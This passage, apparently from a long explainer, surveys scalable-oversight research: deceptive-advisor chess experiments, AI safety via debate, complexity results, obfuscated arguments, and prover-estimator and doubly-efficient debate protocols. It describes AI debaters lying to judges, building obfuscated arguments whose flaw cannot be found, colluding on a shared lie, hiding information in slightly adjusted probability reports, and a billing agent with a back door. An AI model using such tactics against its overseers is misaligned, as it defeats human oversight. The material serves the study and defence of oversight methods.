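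So one player won while trusting the wrong advisor, and the other lost despite having a good idea of who was lying. Alex had deliberately judged the moves instead of the advisors, treating agreement among all three advisors as a strong sign that a move was good and avoiding moves that looked risky. Alex found it much easier to recognise a good move than to come up with one. The beginner couldn't recognise good moves so easily. Zane noticed that the advisors in the second game could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead and had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for the honest one to justify good advice.

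Around the same time, Richard Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, invited forum readers to choose between a truthful and a deceptive AI advisor, and wrote the lines for both. In a fixed, written debate, three readers who posted their choices all picked the deceptive advisor's move, including one stronger player than Willis. Another first sided with the truthful advisor but lost trust in it when its argument ran to more moves than the reader could follow. The test was hard because the two moves were fairly close in strength.

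For a second position, Willis let readers question the advisors. One reader asked each one several questions, tried to set traps, and announced a bluff to see how they would react. This reader ended up 75% confident in the deceptive advisor and chose its move, which turned a clearly better position into a clearly worse one. All the traps concerned one possible reply by the opponent, but a different reply refuted the move. The reader thought catching the mistake would have taken at least two more questions to the truthful advisor.

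### How much do the chess games show?

Two games and a few forum answers are far too few to estimate how often people can spot a hostile advisor. The participants also objected that, in the first game, the advisors weren't much better than Alex, the time limit was short, and the opponent was so weak that a few good suggestions were nearly enough to win. The deceptive advisors could also spend a long time helping, while an AI advising on something important might need only one bad decision. One deceptive advisor concluded that they had played the role too badly to teach anyone much about a superhuman AI.

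In the second game, the beginner didn't know chess notation well and at least once played a different move from the one the advisors had suggested. Zane saw this as a flaw in the experiment. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people taking advice from a much more capable AI would also be confused and short of time, and that a good advisor should expect this and help them avoid mistakes. Another replied that a player who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every advisor were honest. If notation caused the loss, the game is weak evidence about deception, but an honest advisor who can't make itself understood also offers little protection.

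People also disagreed about how much the player should be able to learn from the advisors' past moves. A chess player soon sees whether a suggestion worked, and Alex noted who had recommended the bad ones. If the advisors could play practice games against each other, the player could watch who won. Zane wanted to forbid this, because nobody could do a trial run of the decisions the experiment was meant to represent. But one commenter pointed out that advisors who answer each other's suggestions move by move are more or less playing a game. The commenter suggested allowing each advisor one recommendation and one reply to a question from the player. That would fix the problem but take away much of the honest advisor's chance to expose a lie.

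Researchers can run many more trials when AI systems play all the roles. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a model called Arthur classifies an input using evidence selected by another model, either Merlin, which tries to help it, or Morgana, which tries to mislead it. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses the same three roles, but Merlin and Morgana choose from a list of concepts that another model has extracted from the data. Arthur can decline to answer, and it counts as safe from Morgana if it answers correctly or abstains, so it doesn't need to know which model chose the evidence, and it isn't told. The judge in Christiano's game, by contrast, must accept one of the two proposals.

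### Is there a friendly advisor at all?

Adding a second advisor can make the first one less truthful. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who has to estimate an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 and can consult one or two advisors. Each advisor has some private information and wants the leader's decision to be somewhat too high or too low. If a false report would shift the decision by more than twice the advisor's bias, it would overshoot the advisor's target so far that telling the truth is better for the advisor. When the leader also listens to someone else, each report carries less weight, so a lie shifts the decision less and can become worthwhile. If everyone has equally good information, one report shifts the decision by 0.25 when there is one advisor and by 0.20 when there are two honest ones. An advisor who wants the decision to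 be 0.11 too high would therefore tell the truth as the only advisor but lie if a second, honest one were added. Migrow and colleagues find that a leader may do best to dismiss the more like-minded advisor to keep the better-informed one honest. Their advisors are only mildly biased and never argue with each other, so the result may not apply to a fully hostile advisor facing a friendly one.

Christiano's game assumes that one advisor is friendly. This is reasonable if the game is a test where researchers submit a friendly advisor and others try to build a hostile one that can beat it. But a manager with two powerful AI systems and a billing system to approve may have no good reason to believe that either AI is friendly. If both companies in *Verde*'s setup cheat in different ways, the referee will catch one and accept the other's wrong result. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable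 Oversight* (2026) relies even more on good intentions, since both of its advisors aim to find the right answer, look for the crux of their disagreement, and can change their minds. Two advisors that had learned to please the judge could agree on a wrong answer this way. Debate is meant to avoid the assumption by rewarding each AI for beating the other, so that neither has to be friendly.

Even if a friendly advisor exists, it may be less capable than the hostile one. Christiano gives the example of a team that builds an unusually eloquent advisor and tells the judge to believe whoever is more eloquent. This works until someone builds a more eloquent hostile advisor. Christiano therefore wanted solutions to hold against a very broad range of hostile advisors, without assuming that the friendly one is at least as capable. Even an equally capable friendly advisor may fail to protect the judge.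 In the second chess game, the honest advisor was about as strong as the two deceptive ones and saw that the capture was a mistake, but couldn't convince the player in time.

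## How is debate meant to make lying lose?

In a debate, the judge should hear about a lie from the AI that profits by exposing it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. It has five steps:

1. Both AIs receive the same question.
2. Each AI states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
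4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each AI tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge might be told to pick whichever AI said the most useful true thing. The two AIs can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as Go and chess programs do. After training, users can skip the debate and just take the answer.

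In this version, both AIs choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign sides instead, which forces one AI to defend something false. Rewards can also depend on how confident the judge is, rather than only on who wins. In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described a setup where a judge who is 75% confident in one side gives that side a small reward and the other a small penalty. The judge can stay at 50–50 if neither side has made a complete case, even if one of them argued well.

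### A debate about refunds

In a debate, the billing agent that tested a hundred refunds, saw three fail, and showed the manager five good ones faces a second AI. The agent claims that all the refunds are right, and the second AI claims that some are wrong. The agent shows its five good refunds. The second AI ignores them and names refund 61, where a customer who sent back an £80 order received £8. The agent replies that the customer returned only one item, worth £8. The second AI says that the warehouse slip lists the whole order. The manager opens the slip, sees that it does, and rules against the agent.

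The manager has read one slip and none of the code. If all hundred refunds had been right, the second AI would have had no real failure to report. If it had invented one, the first AI would have pointed the manager to the record that disproved it.

The debate followed only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues see this as the reason debates can be short. If an AI could make ten different statements at each of 20 turns, there would be 10^20 possible debates. The judge reads only one, but it is informative because both sides picked their best statements. For the same reason, an AI that abandons its claim halfway through should lose. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win,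 because Bali was good enough to beat Alice's original answer.

### What has to be true for lies to lose

The proposal rests on one premise, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, and their own early evidence was informal. They built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle around it, and the argument narrows until it turns on a pixel that Alice can reveal. They found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew the game. (Later experiments tested the premise on people more carefully.)

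The premise depends partly on the judge, who must get the last small question right. A judge can sometimes do this even when the subject is unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one AI says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. The argument shrinks to a single inference, and a judge who doesn't know what the terms mean may still see whether the conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept. That AI can't then retreat to another step, because it has already committed to where the first mistake is.

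The judge must also accept that one refuted claim is enough to lose, even if the same AI made another, more moving point. The judge must be willing to give up a false belief, too. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, so a judge who believed a lie beforehand might still believe it after a perfect rebuttal. Finally, the judge needs genuine evidence. For example, two AIs can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the judge the coin.

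The debaters must also meet some conditions. The honest one must be able to find the flaw in a lie, which is why Irving and colleagues want the two to be about equally strong. Both must play close to their best, and they must compete with each other, because a shared reward for seeming honest would let them agree on a lie.

Lying loses only if a debater exposes the lie and the judge recognises the refutation. If either of them fails, the lie wins, even if the other performs perfectly.

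### Why a second debater makes a weak judge more powerful

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how far debate could extend a judge's reach in the best case. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that can perform only quick checks, meaning checks that run in polynomial time. The number of steps in such a check grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

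Without help, this judge can settle only questions that are quick to answer, a class called P. With one AI that makes one statement, the judge can also confirm answers that are quick to check once found, a class called NP. The conference schedule is an example, since the AI can prove that a schedule without clashes exists by showing one.

But suppose the AI says no such schedule exists. No single example can prove this, and the judge can't go through every possible schedule. An opponent solves the problem, because it wins by producing a schedule that works. If the opponent is certain to find one whenever one exists, the judge can conclude from its failure that there is none.

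With more turns, a debate can settle claims that mix "there is" with "for every". One example is the claim that White can force a win in a chess position within 20 moves. It means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on, ending in checkmate. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are around 10^59 ways to play 20 moves each. The debaters settle the claim by playing one game. If the claim is true and both play perfectly, White wins. The judge only has to know the rules and recognise checkmate.

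Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This follows from the known result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" choices followed by a quick check. One debater makes the "there is" choices, the other makes the "for every" choices, and the judge does the check. The idea of players with unlimited computing power competing before a quick judge goes back to work on alternating computation by Chandra and colleagues in 1981.

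### How strong the debaters have to be

The argument about the missing schedule works only if the opponent would certainly have found a schedule if one existed. An ordinary opponent might stay silent just because the search was too hard.

The theorem can require far more computation from the honest AI than from the judge, as counting primes shows. Suppose two AIs disagree about how many primes there are below some 100-digit number. They can repeatedly halve the disputed range, as in Christiano's advisor game, and after about 330 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge does some addition along the way and then tests that number, which is easy. But the honest AI had to know the exact count at the start. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps close to the square root of the range, or about 10^50 here. A machine performing a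 billion billion steps a second would need more than 10^24 years.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework assumes the honest side can simulate an exponential number of steps, which limits where it applies. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, add that the opponent has to identify which of the other side's subclaims is false, which can be much harder than producing the subclaims. An unlimited opponent can always do this, but when the debaters are limited, a false argument may have a flaw that neither side can find. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

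Irving and colleagues described the PSPACE result as an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in the class. For questions too hard for both AIs, they wanted the judge to reward an AI that admits ignorance and can defend the admission, perhaps by showing that the argument would take longer than the debate allows. That reward has to be limited, because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

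### The first experiment, on handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters could see the whole picture. The judge, a small neural network, saw only a few inked pixels and had to work out the digit. The researchers trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and left it unchanged after that. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four.

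In the debate, one AI argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each AI's moves. It simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so it came close to the best possible play.

| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
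|---|---|---|
| Judge with random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest AI wins, liar free to change its claim | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Honest AI wins, liar commits to one digit | 88.9% | 85.2% |

The results favoured honesty, especially when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, because it then couldn't change its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. This held even though the liar could choose any of the nine wrong digits and the researchers counted the honest AI as losing if even one of them fooled the judge. The honest AI also did better when it moved second. With four pixels and a liar free to change its claim, an honest AI that moved first won only 51.0% of the time.

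The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% slightly overstates the benefit of debate. The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but compared only two in the debates with commitment. The 74.4% figure is a fairer comparison because the judge also chose among all ten digits. Since the baseline used random pixels, the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would have done if a single advisor had chosen them.

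In most of the successful lies, the dishonest AI passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels. The easiest way to prove that a 5 isn't an 8 is to show the blank space where the 8 would have ink, and the honest AI wasn't allowed to do that.

### Human judgement as an oracle

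The PSPACE result treats the judge as a program, but nobody has a program for human judgment. Later theory therefore uses a human-judgment oracle, a mathematical stand-in for a person who answers simple questions. In Li and colleagues' definition, the oracle takes a question written as a string of bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The debaters and the judge can send it questions but can't look inside it.

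Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher tells an AI to collect the published studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. A computer can do the statistics, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, and a person would need far too long to judge every study. So the AI writes out the whole analysis, including its prediction of what a person would say about each study. A second AI then points to one step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

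The oracle is also why theorists want two AIs. A single untrusted prover can convince a quick judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the known method rewrites the judge's checks as algebra. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this could work for human judgement, because it would require reading the code behind that judgement. Debate between two AIs needs only the judge's answers, so its guarantee holds even when no one can inspect how the judge reaches them.

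In this model, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. If people consistently miss a certain methodological flaw, a study with that flaw counts as sound, and a debater who predicts their mistake counts as honest. The proofs show that a debate can reproduce the conclusion people would have reached by carefully judging every step, but not that this conclusion is true.

### How much of the debate must the judge read?

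The idea of a judge who reads only part of a debate is older than AI safety. *Probabilistic Debate Systems* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a voter too busy to catch more than a few snippets of a debate between two candidates. According to Drucker's summary of the result in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which a judge who picks places at random needs to read only a constant number of bits of what the debaters wrote.

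*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to be sure of reaching the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well. The measure counts bits of both the question and the debate, but doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

The main example is a computation written as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and return one. An AND gate, for instance, returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice says the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob says it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final output is wrong, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, because applying every gate correctly would have produced the right answer. Bob points to such a gate, and the judge checks it.

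If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge needs log₂(*s*) bits to read which gate Bob means, one bit for the output that Alice gave it, and two for its inputs. The total is at most

log₂(*s*) + 3.

For a circuit of about a million gates (2^20), this comes to 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds only one more bit. If Bob points to an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and Alice has written down an output of 1, Alice loses.

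Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to everything that debate can efficiently decide. The second AI can check the judge's reasoning in the same way, so the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that this number can't be much lower when every bit of the question could affect the answer. The judge must then be able to reach any of those bits, which requires reading at least log₂(*n*) bits for a question of *n* bits. Choosing at random what to read could save at most about three bits.

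They conclude that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits to settle a question a million bits long, however hard it is. This seems too optimistic as a general figure, because 20 is roughly the minimum for a question of that length and their method can need more. If checking the original debate took a circuit with *n*² gates, where *n* is the question's length in bits, the upper bound would be 43 bits, which is still tiny compared with the whole question.

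The count doesn't measure how hard each bit is for a person to judge. Checking an AND gate takes a second and deciding whether a study has a clear flaw might take an afternoon, but each settles one yes-or-no question. Mistakes also add up, as they do when checking a single advisor. A person who reads each bit correctly 99% of the time would get all 23 right only about 79% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to the count when the debaters have limited computing power, when they can't see how the judge works, or when the debate includes questions about human values.

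The judge may take away more than a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an AI can usually win with many sets of true statements and can choose among them for its own purposes. In the refund debate, an AI might win fairly while taking all its examples from one supplier, leaving the manager with a low opinion of that supplier. Holland and colleagues analyse a debate in which one AI reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. By adjusting each report slightly, the AI can convey information about an unrelated matter without hurting its chance of winning. Each report conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest letting the opponent look for a consistent lean across several rounds, though this gives the judge more work.

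### Choosing a rule for the verdict

So far the judge has ruled against whoever got a fact wrong, but often both sides have true evidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) considers a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists who know all the cases argue opposite sides, and the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Suppose there were 40 increases, and 32 of them support one side. Both economists can easily find four good examples, so the politician can't tell from the examples which side is right.

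The politician can still learn something by making the task harder, for instance by announcing a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. Name length has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit.

Heckett and Conitzer calculate how well such rules can work. The stronger side can put together 35,960 sets of four examples, and the weaker side only 70. In one rule, the politician randomly marks about 0.45% of all possible sets as favoured for each economist, and a favoured set beats any set that isn't favoured. The stronger side will have about 160 favoured sets, while the weaker side will usually have none. If both sides present a favoured set, a table of coin tosses made in advance decides the winner, and the stronger side can almost always find a set that wins. With a suitable table, the rule picks the right economist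 at least 99.99% of the time, as long as each economist knows what the other could say.

If the debaters can't see each other's options, the politician can rank all possible sets at random and choose whoever presents the higher-ranked one. The weaker side then wins with probability 70/(70 + 35,960), or about 0.2%. In general, under this condition, no method can guarantee that errors fall much faster than the ratio between the two sides' options grows.

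Finding the best rule is much harder than finding a good one. Given a complete description of the situation and a rule, a computer can quickly work out how often the rule will fail. But deciding whether a rule exists that never fails is NP-complete. Finding the rule with the fewest errors is at least as hard, since it would reveal whether the minimum is zero. Even calculating how often a rule fails is quick only relative to the size of the description, and the politician's full rule would be a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns.

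Two of their smaller results are surprising. First, leaving some verdicts partly to chance can reduce errors. In one of their examples, a rule with random verdicts fails 5% of the time, while any rule that always names a definite winner fails at least 5.6% of the time. Second, giving the right side more arguments can make the outcome worse. They describe a game like rock-paper-scissors in which the right side always holds the one item that beats its opponent's, so the judge can avoid all errors. If the right side instead holds all three items but can't see what the other side has, it may pick the wrong one, and every rule fails at least one time in six.

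The low error rates depend on the right side having more evidence to present. In the refund debate it had less, since the honest AI had three bad refunds to show and the AI defending the faulty system had 97 good ones. If each AI could present one refund, the random ranking would favour the honest AI only 3% of the time. One proven failure was enough to refute the claim because the claim covered every refund. It would not have settled whether most refunds were right.

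## What if an argument is too complex to refute?

In a debate, the honest AI has to show the judge which of its opponent's subclaims is false. But a real debater has limited computing power, so it may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which subclaim is false.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described running into this problem in debates between people. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers made each side list its claims and continued the debate on just one of them. When debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest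 of the debate. (With people, a teammate stood in for the copy.)

None of the rule changes stopped obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater would make a long argument in which nearly every step was right, and neither debater could say which step was wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics problem they were studying. However, their evidence is a few worked examples rather than a count of how often the tactic won.

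The judge couldn't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones were long too. One honest argument had about 30 claims before even half of it was laid out. The two debaters' estimates for its smallest claims never differed by much more than 4 percentage points (100% against 96%), so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

### One false step among a thousand

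Arithmetic shows how someone can know an argument is false without being able to find the fault. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Those are easy to find by trial and error. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still run this kind of test quickly, but no efficient way to find the factors is known.

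Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no bigger than its square root. Alice divides the range from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly 999 of these subclaims are true. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one is false, but he would have to find the factor to tell which. If he picks an interval at random, he has one chance in 1,000 of being right, and Alice then divides that interval into 1,000 smaller ones. After three rounds, Bob has one chance in a billion of having led the judge to the false claim.

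Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that a mistake in his short proof would be easy to find, while a factor would not. But they also gave a method that needs no special mathematics. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, because if both were true, F would be true as well. Bob knows this but can't tell which one is false. Alice can split each statement again in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. Bob would have to check 512 of them for an even chance of finding it.

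### Why limited computing power breaks the guarantee

The result that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later made the same assumption when they used cross-examination to extend the result to NEXP, a larger class where the supporting argument may be exponentially long. They had hoped that real debaters could get some of the same benefit by exploring a few branches of an argument too large for anyone to write out.

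They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only their answers to questions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are questions for which a debater can write out the whole argument and a judge who may toss coins can check it. That leaves out much of what experts know. A physicist may be rightly 90% sure of an answer because the problem resembles hundreds of earlier ones, but be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

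Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could still trust an argument if it was small enough to search completely, or robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if many steps were wrong. Later protocols build on one or the other of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that each side write out its full argument before the debate, so that the honest side could quote the faulty passage. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work if the argument was short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns this idea into a theorem. As in the caffeine example, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one that Bob disputes. Obfuscation fails because each step is simple enough for Bob to check, so he can go through them until he finds the error.

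The guarantee is strong because the honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer also doesn't grow with the length of the task.

When people would disagree about a question, Alice predicts how they would split. She might say that 75% of raters would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their split with Alice's prediction. The sample must be larger if the final result is more sensitive to the human answers. Suppose that shifting the chance of each human answer by up to one percentage point can shift the chance of the final result by at most *K* points. The judge then needs a number of ratings proportional to *K*². For a fragile task, *K* can be as large as the number of steps. The protocol saves human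 effort only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even when *K* is 1, settling one dispute would take about 20 million ratings with the figures in the published protocol, because the judge has to estimate the raters' split to within a sixth of a percentage point.

The larger drawback is that Alice must write everything out in human terms. For the billing system, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. An AI may have learned shortcuts that make this very wasteful. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps.

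If Alice writes only her own 1,000 steps and then expands the one that Bob disputes, for a total of 2,000, Bob has to know which shortcut gave the wrong answer, and obfuscation returns. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob challenge Alice to solve similar problems whose answers he has planted. In the example with primes, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask Alice which interval contains a factor. If she can't say, the judge has reason to doubt her claims about the original number. This works only for some problems.

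### Estimating instead of finding the error

Another approach is to stop asking Bob to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have him say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small reward if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
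2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the main claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for all the subclaims together, including how they depend on each other. If these new estimates imply a different figure for the main claim, in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they imply a change in the other direction, she loses in the same way.
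4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim for the next round.
5. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question, and Bob's estimate is scored against that answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round.

In the prime example, Bob says the number is almost certainly not prime. He estimates that each of the 1,000 intervals is 99.9% likely to be free of factors and that exactly one contains a factor, which is consistent. Alice would profit by naming an interval where 99.9% is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. So an argument whose flaw neither side can find now counts against the AI that made it.

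Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't, on average, tell from the truth, and that he needs only moderately more computation than she does. How much more depends on the number of subclaims in each round, *q*, because Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q). That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and around 10^89 for 99, so the theorem is useful only when *q* is small. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to build this Bob, because its construction consults the true answers at every step, so training would have to find him some other way.

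An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of changing. Suppose Alice's claim is true but depends on all 99 of its subclaims being true. Bob can say that each subclaim is 98% likely and, treating them as independent, that the main claim is 14% likely. His estimates are consistent with each other, and Alice can show an error of at most two points on any subclaim, although his estimate for the main claim is 86 points too low.

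The judge will therefore reject true claims that Alice can support only with fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because their protocol can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. In their software example, Alice would have to supply enough tests that her case didn't depend on any single one.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

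The two AIs must also have similar knowledge. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method needs Bob to know what Alice knows, for example because they are copies of one model. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't answer.

### Penalising fragile arguments

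Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, along with a number of levels *d* and a limit *ρ* on how sensitive an argument may be. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If the agreed rule doesn't lead from these answers to her claim, she loses.
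3. Bob calculates how sensitive her claim is to errors in the subclaims. If the result is above *ρ*, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
5. After *d* levels, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

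Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that has carried out a piece of social science. It claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and everyone has agreed to accept this if a majority of sound published papers support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, no more than half of them do, so she has misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. These are all among her supposed supporters. If Bob picks one supposed supporter at random, his chance of picking a misreported paper is at least

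(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice has lied about. He only needs to see how her argument fits together.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the claim. A single misreported paper would overturn the majority, and a random check among the 50 would find it only 2% of the time. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol instead lets him show that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice then loses even if all 50 papers support the claim. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions of human judgement, where people should be suspicious of a conclusion that one doubtful answer could reverse.

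Their measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. Suppose someone wants to overturn a conclusion by changing some of the answers that support it. They can choose at random which answers to change, as long as the changes always overturn the conclusion. If they can keep each answer's chance of being changed to a quarter or less, and no lower limit works, the sensitivity is 4. In general, it is 1 divided by the lowest limit that works.

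Bob can also use the calculation to choose which subclaims to check. He gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of changes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum equals the sensitivity. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, overturning the majority means changing at least 17 of them. Each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or just under 4. Bob picks papers with probability proportional to their weights, so if her conclusion is false, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper she lied about.

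If Alice's first answer is wrong, each level leads Bob from one false claim to another with probability at least 1/*ρ*. A whole run therefore exposes her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is at least 1/64. For comparison, with 99 subclaims at each level, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses a run, so the judge can reject her claim after a single loss. The judge can repeat the debate until the risk of missing a lie is acceptably small. The table shows how the results vary with the kind of argument, assuming that the limit *ρ* is high enough to allow it.

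| Alice's argument at each of three levels | Sensitivity | Lowest chance of exposing a lie in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority must be true; she claims 66 of 99 | Just under 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| A majority must be true; she claims 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

Each run takes one human answer. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one in total, but the AIs would have to work through all 970,299 claims to find the one to ask about.

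### What the guarantees mean for training

Li and colleagues' protocol also gives a different kind of guarantee, which matters if debates are supposed to train the AIs.

In their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by playing honestly whatever the other does. Bob uses the same method against every Alice. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply. For every dishonest Alice, some Bob can beat her, but a different Alice may require a different Bob.

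Both AIs keep changing during training. If Alice finds a new way to mislead before Bob has adapted, lying earns her a reward and training reinforces it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply to her. When an AI has a dominant strategy, it matters less if it hasn't caught up with its opponent's latest tricks, because the right way to play doesn't depend on them. Li and colleagues say this makes training much more stable and practical, though their paper contains only theory.

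The protocols also differ in which questions they cover. Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee. When its assumptions hold and training reaches the equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε* over the whole range of questions, where *ε* is a small allowance for error. If *ε* is 1%, she gets more than 95% of them right, but the theorem doesn't specify which ones she gets wrong. That may be fine for teaching an AI to be generally accurate, but it is much less reassuring for a billing agent, which could be honest about every file except the one with a back door.

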